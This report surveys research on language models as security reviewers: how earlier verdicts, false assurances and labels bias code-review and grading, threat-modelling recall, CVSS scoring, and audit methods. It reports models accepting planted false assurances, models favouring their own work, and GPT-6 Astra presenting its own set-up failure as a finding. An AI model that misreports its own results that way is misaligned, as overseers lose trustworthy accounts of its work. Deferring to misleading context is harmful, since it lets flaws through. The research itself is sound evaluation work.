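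| Earlier verdict in the prompt | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 435 | Sound functions flagged, of 435 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 123 | 100 | 55% |
| None | 227 | 215 | 51% |
| VULNERABLE | 301 | 294 | 51% |

Changing SAFE to VULNERABLE raised recall from 28% to 69%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 23% to 68%. The model flagged 178 more vulnerable functions and 194 more sound ones, so 48% of the additional flags were right, which is no better than picking the additional functions at random. A test that contained only vulnerable code would have missed the false positives and made the change look like a great improvement.

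The same pattern holds across the experiment. Shahriar and colleagues compared the gaps in recall and false positive rate for all 48 combinations of model, context and wording. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994, so for every 10 points that recall rose, the false positive rate rose by about 9.9. They describe the context as making a model more or less likely to say "vulnerable" without making it better at recognising vulnerable code.

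However, most of the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from sound ones to begin with, so they had little ability to lose. With the neutral prompt, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52% of the vulnerable functions and 49% of the sound ones, which is barely better than chance. Random guessing at two different rates would also produce a slope of 1. The result is therefore good evidence that context doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, but weaker evidence that context leaves an existing ability intact.

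Claude was somewhat better at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones with the neutral prompt, flagging 73% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the sound ones. When the author was the security engineer, the rates were 83% and 80%, and after the warning about a breach both were 67%. The added context may therefore have made Claude worse at telling the two apart, as well as changing how readily it flagged functions.

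Some of the false positives may also be real flaws. Each function labelled sound is a version in which developers had fixed one known vulnerability, but it could contain others. If so, the models are better at telling the versions apart than these results suggest.

The models' explanations are further evidence that they hadn't found more flaws. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when the author was the security engineer, but missed them with the neutral prompt and when the author was the junior developer. It named the actual flaw in two cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. In one wrong answer, it reported a dangling pointer that didn't exist, when the real flaw was that duplicate names in a file could crash the program. Nine cases is a small sample, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words, but a benchmark that checks only the verdict would have counted all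 nine as successes.

Adding alarming context is a poor way to improve a reviewer. Only 14 of the 48 combinations had a version of the context that raised recall above the neutral level by more than it raised the false positive rate. All 14 involved open-weight models, and the gains were under 4 points.

### When context is legitimate evidence

A sensible human reviewer might also look harder at a junior developer's code, or at code that a scanner had flagged. Shahriar and colleagues accept that a changed verdict doesn't prove bias by itself, but they give two reasons to think the models were taking a shortcut. First, closer inspection of sound code shouldn't raise the false positive rate, because there are no flaws to find. Second, a good reputation doesn't remove a flaw, yet reassuring context often made models miss flaws they could otherwise detect.

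This reply shows that alarming context didn't simply make the models more careful, but they may still have been right to treat the context as evidence. Suppose half of all functions are vulnerable, and a scanner flags 80% of the vulnerable ones and 40% of the sound ones. A flagged function is then vulnerable two times out of three (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). A reviewer who can't tell from the code should call every flagged function vulnerable, despite the many false alarms. This strategy couldn't work in the experiment, because every function appeared with both verdicts, but the models had no way of knowing that.

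The changes in judgement caused by framing can be defended in a similar way. If the person requesting the review says that false alarms cause delays, an unsure reviewer has a reason to flag less. Looking for guideline violations is also a different task from looking for vulnerabilities, since code can break a guideline without being exploitable. The largest effect in the study came from framing, and for these reasons it is the hardest to call a bias.

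The evidence of bias is stronger when models respond to an author's general reputation. A reputation for writing efficient code changed the judgements of four of the five open-weight models more than a security background did, even though it is a weak indicator of whether someone writes secure code.

Even when an earlier verdict is good evidence, relying on it defeats the purpose of a second opinion. If a scanner wrongly flags a function and the model agrees because the scanner flagged it, the team will see two matching verdicts and be more confident than it should be.

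### Trusting assurances and checking alarms

A label such as SAFE gives a model nothing specific to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested more detailed claims. They built a program that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function and the checks that protect each one. Using pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, they gave models either true or false notes about the same operations. The false notes were either false assurances, which described a check missing from the vulnerable version as present, or false alarms, which described a check present in the patched version as missing or inadequate.

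The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms instead raised the share of patched functions it correctly cleared, from 67% with true notes to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

This result suggests that notes do more than change a model's readiness to flag vulnerabilities. If that were their only effect, false alarms should have pushed the model towards "vulnerable" about as much as false assurances pushed it towards "safe".

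Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven more models. They had fixed their hypothesis and analysis beforehand, although no outside party recorded when. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Kimi-k2.6 hardly responded to either, probably in part because it flagged most functions anyway. The share of vulnerable functions that its successor, kimi-k3, recognised fell by 19 points when it received false assurances, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

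The main problem seems to be that models don't check assurances, although they often could. During its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers about false alarms but only 28% of those about false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent rather than find one that is present. It refuted every false alarm about a function in 48 of 57 cases, but every false assurance in only 36.

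People over-rely on automated advice too. Liu and Gao cite a systematic review of medical decision-support systems, which found that wrong advice led clinicians to make errors they might otherwise have avoided. But neither research team gave human code reviewers the same functions and notes, so we can't tell from their experiments whether models defer more than people do.

Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's recognition of vulnerable functions under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. It worked better to add a separate step that listed the claims the code contradicted, then have the model review the function with that list. In a final test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's recognition from 54% to 66%. A second model,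 qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant.

Showing deepseek-chat all the true notes raised its accuracy by only 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that adds scanner output to a prompt may therefore gain less from the correct assurances than it loses from the wrong ones. The size of that loss in practice is uncertain, because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed the models single functions. A real tool may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder for a model to refute.

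### Why misleading comments had little effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 vulnerable code samples, with and without code comments falsely claiming that the code had passed a security review. The effect of the comments on detection rates ranged from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a smaller test on 30 samples, more elaborate comments were no better at misleading the models.

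This experiment and the one by Shahriar and colleagues had three models in common, two of which gave similar results in both. An explicit SAFE verdict lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall by only 3 points and GPT-5.2's not at all, and Thornton's comments lowered their detection rates by about a point at most. The SAFE verdict cut LLaMA 3.3's recall from 52% to 28%, but the comments cut its detection rate only from 72% to 71%.

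One likely reason is that the flaws in Thornton's samples were easier to see. The samples were short programs written for the test, and conventional scanners could find every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that context matters less for recognisable flaws. Another possible reason is that Thornton put the claim in a comment, which is part of the code under review. Shahriar and colleagues put the earlier verdict in the reviewer's instructions, which a model has more reason to rely on.

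The null result is less certain for the open-weight models than for the commercial ones. With the comments, LLaMA 3.3 missed 12 flaws that it had caught without them, and caught 11 that it had missed. Thornton ran each prompt once, so many of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. With this many changes in a sample of 100, the data would still fit a real drop in detection of up to about 10 points. That is not negligible, though it is much smaller than the 24-point drop after a SAFE verdict.

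The remedy that worked best in Thornton's tests was adding a conventional scanner's findings to the prompt, which raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 27 of 57 missed detections. But every sample was vulnerable, so it's hard to tell whether the model got better at recognising vulnerabilities or just became more likely to flag any code.

### From verdicts to graded scores

Labels can also change graded ratings. In *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), four models rated plans for defending computer networks from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). Each set included one deliberately poor plan. These poor plans averaged 1.76 without a label, but 3.44 when the researchers labelled them "optimal". The best plans according to the researchers' formula averaged 4.82 without a label, so the false label closed more than half the gap. Calling the best plans poor lowered their average rating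 by only 0.44.

Clearer criteria reduced the label's effect a little. In that test, the prompt told the models to judge how far each plan reduced the attacker's chance of success, and the "optimal" label raised the poor plan's rating by 1.68 points. When Malacaria and Zhang asked for a more general assessment of strengths and weaknesses, the label raised it by 2.23 points. Telling a model that it had written a plan made no difference on average.

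Earlier scores have a similar but usually smaller effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from the lower part of the scale. These prompts lowered the average grade from seven of the eight models by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The effect was weakest on the five code-review tasks, where it averaged 0.05 points and may have been due to chance. Across all the tasks, grades were generally lower when the prompt gave an earlier score than when it only called the text a revision. The score may not explain the whole difference, because prompts with a score also included an attempt number.

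The same researchers ran a test that more closely resembles checking an existing severity rating. GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 business messages that another model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of the labels when it saw only the message, but only 11% when it also saw the wrong label. A model that is shown a vendor's "Medium" rating may likewise correct fewer mistakes than one that rates the flaw without seeing the vendor's rating.

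None of these experiments asked for a CVSS score, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size in CVSS scoring. They probably would run in the same direction for metrics that the evidence leaves open. Suppose an attacker can use a flaw over the internet to alter a little data without a victim's help, but the vulnerability report doesn't establish whether the attacker needs an account or how much data leaks. If the rater assumes an ordinary account and a minor leak, the score is 5.4 (Medium). With no account and a serious leak, it is 8.2 (High). An earlier rating of Critical could lead the rater to choose the more severe option for both metrics, even though it adds no facts about the flaw. It should have less influence on a metric that the vulnerability report settles, such as the attack vector here.

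Feng and colleagues suspect that reporters' claims about impact in bug bounty reports raise models' scores. A direct test of such cues should count changed CVSS values separately for metrics that the report gives enough evidence to determine and metrics that it doesn't. If only the second group changes, marking those metrics as undetermined might remove much of the problem. If the first group changes too, the cue is overriding the evidence, and hiding the cue would be safer.

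## Judging whether a design is sound

The code-review tests had known correct answers, which designs rarely have. A reviewer who approves a design also claims more than a rater who gives a flaw a low severity score, because approval implies that nobody has missed a serious threat anywhere in the system.

In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues describe threat modeling as asking four questions: what the analysts are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did "a good enough job". Most experiments test the second question by counting the threats that people or models list. A design reviewer has to answer the fourth, and a long list of correct threats isn't enough to do that.

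### A service that trusts its network

Suppose a company's billing service sends invoices to any program that asks, without checking its identity. A firewall lets only machines on the company's internal network reach the service. One reviewer approves the design because outsiders can't get in, while another rejects it because malware on a single employee's laptop could download every invoice.

The reviewers agree about the firewall and the missing check. Their verdicts differ because the design works only if no attacker ever controls a machine inside the network, and the design document doesn't mention this assumption. Once the designers state the assumption, the reviewers can check it. If visitors' laptops join the same network, the assumption is false and the first reviewer should reject the design. If the network contains only the billing service and one tightly controlled server, the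 second reviewer might accept the design.

Beyer, who works for the firm Oak Security, argues that most established threat-modelling methods still make this assumption, which dates from a time when companies had a clear boundary between inside and outside. Beyer's method, TRACE, has analysts ask at every connection what happens if the source of a request is already compromised. Asking this would have exposed the problem with the billing service, but Beyer presents no experiment showing that reviewers who use TRACE miss fewer threats or agree more often.

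Fixing one assumption can also reveal another. Suppose the company makes every employee log in before reading an invoice. An accounts clerk with a valid login could still copy the whole database and sell it. Beyer distinguishes what people are permitted to do from how much harm they could do with that permission, and thinks most methods examine only the first. A reviewer can nearly always find one more way to cause harm, so someone has to decide which attackers the design must withstand before it can be approved. That is partly a business decision.

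A safety case can have the same gap. The designers might argue that the invoices are safe because the firewall blocks outside traffic, and attach a year of test results as proof. A reviewer who checks every written step will find no error, because the weak step is an unwritten assumption that blocking outside traffic is enough to keep the invoices safe.

This makes verdicts hard to score. With an answer key that lists the billing service as flawed, the first reviewer's verdict would count as wrong, even if that reviewer knew that the company's network was properly isolated.

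### How many threats people find

STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist, is named after six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts diagram how data moves through the system, then consider which types apply to each part.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured both the wrong threats that people list and the real ones they miss. Forty-one master's students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and three lectures of training, and spent an average of 25 hours per team.

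Of the 260 threats the teams reported, 211 (81%) were correct. But on average, teams found only 36% of the threats that applied to their part of the system, and a typical team found about a quarter. Individual teams ranged from 13% to 96%. The team that found 96% also reported the most incorrect threats, 15, and had the smallest diagram. Teams that spent longer on the analysis didn't find more correct threats.

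A reader who checked one of these lists would find mostly valid threats, and might wrongly conclude that the analysis was thorough. Low recall also makes an approval weak evidence that a design is sound. Suppose 50 of 100 designs contain one serious flaw each, and a reviewer finds 36% of the flaws and raises no false alarms. The reviewer rejects 18 designs and approves 82, of which 32 (39%) are flawed. A reviewer who found 90% of the flaws would approve 55 designs, of which 5 (9%) would be flawed.

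The 36% figure comes from students, and professionals may do better. It may also overstate how well the teams did, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's published catalogue.

There is less evidence from industry. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team of practitioners used STRIDE and another used a variant meant to produce fewer threats. The researchers judged none of either team's threats incorrect, so both teams had a precision of 100%. However, the researchers confirmed only 12 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats as correct. The precision figure excludes the other 15, which contained too little information to judge.

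*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) also measured precision but not recall. This is understandable, because checking a reported threat is much easier than identifying every threat the participants should have reported.

### Agreement once the assumptions are fixed

The two experts marked the students' reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats. Professionals agree far less often when they rate severity, which might suggest that judging designs is easier.

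But before marking, the experts met and settled which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, the kind of question that divides the reviewers of the billing service. The students also worked from the fixed assumptions that the system didn't check logins or permissions, kept no logs, and didn't encrypt its communications.

Two teams added assumptions that changed which answers were correct. One assumed unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. The other assumed that the system shared its storage with other systems, which added ways for information to leak. The experts took both assumptions into account when marking, so two teams with the same threat list could have earned different scores.

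The experts also judged one threat at a time. Two reviewers could agree on all 260 threats and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The disagreement rate of less than 4% is therefore a best case, and it is weak evidence of how often reviewers would disagree about whole designs.

Reviewers at work usually have to assume more than the students did. NCSC's *threat modeling report* (2025), an interview study from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, found that organisations struggle to obtain documentation about the systems they model. Interviewees valued threat modelling at least as much for making developers aware of security as for uncovering threats. An incomplete threat list can still raise that awareness, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the design is sound.

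### Models that produce threats

Language models seem to be quite good at listing threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. They tested both tools on two deliberately vulnerable applications, the cloud application AzureGoat and the banking application VulnBank, without giving either tool the list of known flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

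| Application | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, basic input | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat (7 known flaws) | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank (63 known flaws) | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| Both | 39 (56%) | 53 (76%) | 65 (93%) |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison with Microsoft's tool, because the 93% includes a VulnBank result that combines two sets of output, both produced with extra project documentation. Part of the remaining gap is due to the checklist's age. Microsoft's tool missed all ten VulnBank flaws that involve the AI customer-support feature. It covered 35 of the other 53 (66%), compared with 48 (91%) for ThreMoLIA's best result.

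Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications to stop GPT-5 from recognising them, but public descriptions of the flaws may still have been in its training data. They also don't say whether the expert knew which tool had produced each threat, which matters because deciding whether a general threat "covers" a specific flaw requires judgement.

ThreMoLIA's 93% and the students' 36% come from different tasks, so they don't show that the tool does better than people. The students had to find every applicable threat in a catalogue, while ThreMoLIA had to describe flaws that somebody had planted or recorded. One broad threat may cover several such flaws. Adamov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Van Landuyt and colleagues that is a better basis for comparing models with people, because it compares models' threat lists with those of experts and novices.

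The test's larger gap is that it ignores false positives. ThreMoLIA removes threats that a model identifies as hallucinations, and Adamov and colleagues treat the rest as valid because a system has no fixed maximum number of threats. That is reasonable if the aim is to give developers ideas, but a tool that lists every conceivable threat would get a perfect coverage score without helping anyone decide whether to approve the design.

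The VulnBank results also show why rerunning a model is a poor way to confirm that it has missed nothing. ThreMoLIA covered 54 flaws when given some extra documentation, 52 when given more, and 58 when the researchers merged the two results. If the merged result includes everything that either covered, the two results had 48 flaws in common.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. Applied here, that method underestimates the number of flaws. It gives a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which implies that the two results together missed at most one flaw, when they missed five. The method assumes independent samples, which would have shared about 45 flaws, not 48. Results from the same model aren't independent, because a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

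Small models struggle to sort threats that somebody has already described, which should be easier than finding them. The best configuration that Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested without random sampling correctly decided whether a STRIDE category applied to a threat in 26 of 36 cases (72%). Answering "no" every time would have been right in 22 (61%).

Training on security or telecommunications text didn't reliably help. When the prompts included examples, a security-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7 F1 points higher than the ordinary version with the chat template, but 20 points lower without it. The highest accuracy, 83%, came from a tiny telecommunications model that gave usable answers for only two of the six threats.

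### Models that judge a finished design

To test a model's judgement, researchers would have to give it sound designs as well as flawed ones. AzureGoat and VulnBank are both flawed, so the comparison can't show whether ThreMoLIA would have listed fewer or less serious threats if the flaws had been fixed.

A better test would pair each flawed design with a corrected version and ask for a verdict on both. It could also vary the decisive assumption. For the billing service, one version of the document could state that only one tightly controlled server shares the network, another could state that visitors use it too, and a third could leave this out. A good judge would approve the first version if the company accepts the remaining risk, reject the second, and ask who else uses the network in the third. A judge that gave all three the same verdict would be ignoring the most important evidence,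 even if its explanation sounded sensible.

The closest experiment is Malacaria and Zhang's test of how well models judge plans for defending computer networks. The models could tell poor plans from the best ones until a false label of "optimal" raised the poor plans' ratings. But the researchers had a formula for the quality of each plan, which reviewers of a real architecture don't have. Telling a terrible plan from an excellent one is also much easier than finding a single missing assumption in a decent one.

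Liu and Gao found that language models tend to trust false assurances when reviewing code. This could be a particular problem in design review, since design documents contain many assurances, such as a statement that the service encrypts all its traffic. A code reviewer can check such claims against the code, but a design reviewer often can't, because the code doesn't exist yet.

Beyer warns that language models used carelessly also add plausible architectural details that the documents don't support. A model reviewing the billing service might assume that the service checks each program's credentials, because well-built services usually do, and approve the design on that basis. Beyer recommends tracing every important threat back to a source document or a stated assumption, and letting senior reviewers judge severity. This is a practitioner's advice rather than an experimental result, but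 the tracing would at least make an invented credential check easy to spot.

People may need help with this kind of judgement too. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on whether diagrams and a model's advice help people decide if a proposed threat is real. It notes that five earlier studies of threat analysis hadn't examined how to support that decision. The experiment would test judgements about individual threats rather than whole designs.

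None of these experiments compared people's or models' verdicts on a complete architecture or a safety case with a trustworthy answer, so they can't provide an accuracy figure for either kind of review. Good results on listing threats justify using a model for suggestions, but not relying on its approval of a design.

### Preference for a model's own work

Developers increasingly have models write plans as well as review them, so a reviewing model may be judging its own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after the researchers allowed for quality. It notes that these studies lacked direct experimental manipulations, which leaves several explanations open. A model might recognise its own output, prefer familiar text, or write in a style it considers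 good.

A model that chooses its own design over a person's isn't necessarily wrong, so a test for bias should examine the pairs in which the person's design is better. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs, each with one of its own designs and one by a person. It chooses its own in 70 pairs, and experts prefer its design in 60. The model looks only slightly biased from these totals, but it might have chosen its own design in 50 of the 60 pairs where that design was better and in 20 of the 40 where the person's was better. It would then be wrong 17% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second.

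Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the human work really was better, quality can't explain that preference, but Epoch judged the work by its own standard. The tasks weren't security reviews, so we don't know how strong the preference would be in those.

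*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the same project, describes a model misjudging its own design. GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models, but it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the calculations wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because it was in the set-up. Across the tasks, models generally did better on clearly defined work than on work that required judgement.

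Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output over competitors' output and could increase it.

Hiding the author's name is unlikely to stop models from favouring their own work. Malacaria and Zhang found that telling a model it had written a plan made no difference, on average, to its ratings. If models favour their own work because of its style or familiar reasoning, they will still do so when the name is removed.

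Even a model with no such preference would be a weak check on its own design. If it wrote the design without mentioning that the billing service trusts every machine on the network, it may miss this again during the review. A model from a different developer might do better, but the six models that scored CVE descriptions often made the same mistakes, so approvals from two different models are weaker evidence than they appear. A person who knows who uses the company's network could settle the question, because they have information that neither model had.

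## Making model ratings usable in security and AI safety review

Teams can get better severity ratings from a model by changing what they show it and what they ask it to produce. The best-supported changes are having ordinary software calculate the score and giving the model scoring rules or labelled examples. Nearly all the evidence concerns software flaws, so anyone using a model to review AI systems will have to test the changes again.

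### Calculating the score and supplying rules

Feng and colleagues point out that arithmetic errors disappear if the model chooses only the CVSS vector and software calculates the score. People make these errors too. In *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) suggest that a sample vector might score 9.0, which is Critical, but the CVSS formula gives 7.1, near the bottom of High.

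Correct arithmetic doesn't fix errors in the vector itself. In Dixit and colleagues' test, calculating scores correctly roughly doubled Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on severity levels, but most of the levels were still wrong.

Mirtaheri and colleagues tried to improve the vector itself. They turned the official definitions into a decision tree for each metric, had security experts check the trees, and rewrote each path as a plain instruction. They then gave five models a balanced set of 100 CVE descriptions for each metric, once with these rules and once with a simpler prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

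| Metric | Simple prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 82% | 90% |
| Attack Complexity | 60% | 83% |
| Privileges Required | 74% | 86% |
| User Interaction | 87% | 90% |
| Scope | 42% | 70% |
| Confidentiality | 39% | 76% |
| Integrity | 37% | 74% |
| Availability | 54% | 92% |
| Average | 59.4% | 82.6% |

The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the longer prompt also added keywords and examples. The researchers adjusted the trees using real NVD records and don't say whether they kept those records out of the test. Some of the paper's averages are also wrong. It reports 81.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano with the rules, but that model's eight results average 74.0%. Even with GPT-4o's accuracy on the individual metrics, a model whose errors were independent would get the whole vector right only about 21% of the time.

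A model can also repeat mistakes in the rules. One rule assigns a Local attack vector if exploitation requires "login or code execution on the target system". CVSS records the need for a login under Privileges Required, so a website flaw that only a logged-in administrator can exploit still has a Network attack vector. A model that followed the rule literally would give the SQL injection flaw from Wunder and colleagues' survey a score of 6.7 (Medium) instead of 7.2 (High).

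Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical devices, uses a model trained on its experts' past assessments, with fixed rules to correct its output. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's F1 score for deciding whether a flaw affected a product was 0.94 in testing and 0.86 in use. The 0.86 may be too high, because the experts could accept the model's draft instead of starting from scratch. They also gave priority to products the model had marked as affected, so they would have been slowest to find its most dangerous mistakes, the affected products it had missed.

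### Separating what a report shows from what it claims

Feng and colleagues tried rewriting four bug bounty reports in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the effect the reporter demonstrated, the capability the attacker gains, the consequences the reporter claims, and the facts the report doesn't establish. The model receives the claims with instructions not to score them.

For the report about changing an account's email address, the new structure lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 6.1 to 4.2. The score was 2.4 with an earlier rewrite that explicitly stated that the reporter did not claim an account takeover. The wording of the summary therefore mattered almost as much as the structure, and whoever writes the summary, here another model, can bias the score.

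Lower scores aren't always better. On a report about code injection, the new structure reduced Opus 5.5's score from 9.8 to 7.8, which is further from the scores published by Huntr (9.4) and the NVD (9.8).

The separate field for the attacker's capability turned out to be important, because a model told to ignore speculation can also ignore the flaw itself. Two of the reporters had demonstrated their attacks harmlessly, one with a ten-second delay and the other with an empty file. Both models in the trial correctly scored what an attacker could do by running commands. But on the report about overwriting files, where the summary described the capability only conditionally, the smaller model counted only the file created in the demonstration and gave a score of 4.0.

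Four reports are enough to suggest a form worth testing, but too few to estimate how much it would improve accuracy. Reporters who know which field determines their reward may also learn to exaggerate in that field.

### Leaving a metric undetermined

The new structure also led the smaller model to mark more metrics as undetermined, 26 across the four reports instead of 10. An analyst may not have time to look up that many facts, but software can find the ones that affect the score by calculating it for every possible value.

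Suppose a flaw gives an attacker complete control without an account or a victim's help, but the report doesn't establish whether the attack works over a network or only locally. The flaw scores 9.8 if it works over a network and 8.4 if it works only locally, so it is urgent either way. A minor data leak over the internet could score anywhere from 3.5 to 5.3, depending on whether the attack requires an account and a victim's click. That range spans the 4.0 limit for card payments, so the analyst should look up those two facts.

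The team also needs a policy for facts that nobody can determine. Opus 5.5 assumed network access for one software library, citing the CVSS guidance on worst cases, and local access for another. Either assumption may be defensible, but a team that applies both can't compare the scores.

How well this works depends on the model. In the earlier tests, GPT-4o almost never declined to answer, while DeepSeek-R1 often gave no usable recommendation.

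### Hiding opinions and reproducing attacks

Controlled tests support hiding the author's name and any earlier verdict, since both can change a model's judgement of the same code. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes a similar problem with AI incident reports, whose commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. Mylius's tool therefore has Claude summarise the harms in a report, then rate them in a separate request that leaves out the commentary.

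*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) takes a similar precaution when a model decides that two records describe the same AI incident. Two more runs judge the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority verdict stands. The paper doesn't measure how much this helps.

Hiding context from the model can remove useful evidence, such as a scanner's correct warning. A team can have the model rate the flaw before and after seeing the warning, and record both ratings. If they differ, an analyst can ask what fact justified the change.

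Reproducing an attack is the best way to establish that a flaw exists, but it doesn't establish how severe the flaw is. Security firms didn't always uphold Claude's High and Critical ratings of real flaws, and reproduction on one machine doesn't show how many customers use the vulnerable configuration.

### Why more models and runs may add little

Suppose three models each rate 80% of flaws correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If half of each model's errors fall on flaws that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the vote is right about 87% of the time. If the models always fail on the same flaws, accuracy stays at 80%, even though the team has paid for three models.

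The six models that scored CVE descriptions were close to that last case, and combining them gained only about one point over GPT-5 alone. Extra runs of one model are even less independent. Another rating of the same text can't fix an error caused by a missing fact, though better evidence can.

Disagreement between models is still useful for finding doubtful cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models sort 6,639 AI incidents into categories and treated agreement as a sign of confidence. That is reasonable for deciding which labels to check first, but using agreement as proof would first require people to check a random sample of the unanimous cases.

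### Auditing a reviewer on 200 cases

Published accuracy figures may not apply to a company's own software, but a local audit takes fairly little work. In an example with invented numbers, a company draws 200 of last year's vulnerability reports at random. Two analysts rate each one without seeing each other's ratings, the model's rating or any published score. They agree on 140 (70%) and settle the other 60 by discussion, still without seeing the model's ratings.

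| Model's rating | Agreed: Critical | Agreed: High | Agreed: Medium | Agreed: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (24) | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| High (62) | 5 | 37 | 18 | 2 |
| Medium (90) | 1 | 8 | 66 | 15 |
| Low (24) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 17 |

The model matches the agreed level in 132 cases (66%), rates 47 too high and rates 21 too low. The company should compare the model with each analyst separately. An agreed rating contains less individual error than one analyst's rating, so comparing the 66% with the analysts' 70% agreement with each other would make the model look better than it is. If the model matches one analyst on 62% of cases and the other on 64%, it agrees with them somewhat less than they agree with each other.

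*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) similarly used the agreement between two researchers as its standard. The researchers checked a model's judgements about which work tasks were involved in AI incidents, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. The model reached only 0.76 against their agreed answers. Because the researchers could see the model's answers, a blind audit might have produced lower figures.

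For the company, the model's most dangerous error is rating a flaw Medium or Low when the analysts rate it High or Critical. In the table, this happened in 10 of the model's 114 Medium or Low ratings, or 8.8%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. If the model gives 3,000 Medium or Low ratings a year, between 150 and 450 serious flaws could end up at the back of the queue.

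The sample is too small to show how safe a Low rating is. Only one of the 24 items rated Low had a serious flaw, but even if none had, the true rate of serious flaws among such items could still be about 12%. The company should add more Low ratings to the audit and analyse them separately.

Next, the company decides which ratings a person should review. Only half of the model's Critical ratings are correct, so an analyst should check all of them before the company stops other work to deal with them. Feng and colleagues also recommend human review of High ratings that depend on a chain of consequences, a Scope change or missing information.

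These checks mostly catch overrating. To catch underrating, the company could also review every Medium or Low rating with an undetermined metric that might raise the score to 7.0 or more. Suppose this rule selects 30 of the 114 lower ratings and catches 7 of the 10 serious flaws. The other 84 ratings would still include three serious flaws (3.6%, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%). Because the company designed the rule using these 200 cases, it needs new cases to test it. It should also keep checking a random sample of the ratings that no rule selects, and repeat the audit when the model changes.

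### Severity scales for AI flaws and incidents

Raters auditing AI safety findings need a shared scale, but none has become standard. Responding to reports about its agents' misbehaviour in September 2026, OpenAI said the field lacks a clear standard even for reporting such cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed a severity score called AIVSS for flaws in AI agents, which can act through tools such as email. Version 0.8 starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, memory and access to tools. Each factor is scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

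Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, and the mitigation factor is 1 unless the assessor can show that safeguards work. In one of OWASP's examples, a defect that leaves gaps in an agent's logs has a CVSS score of 5.3 and factors that add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 2.96 and the final score is 8.3. The first nine worked examples all score between 8.3 and 10.0.

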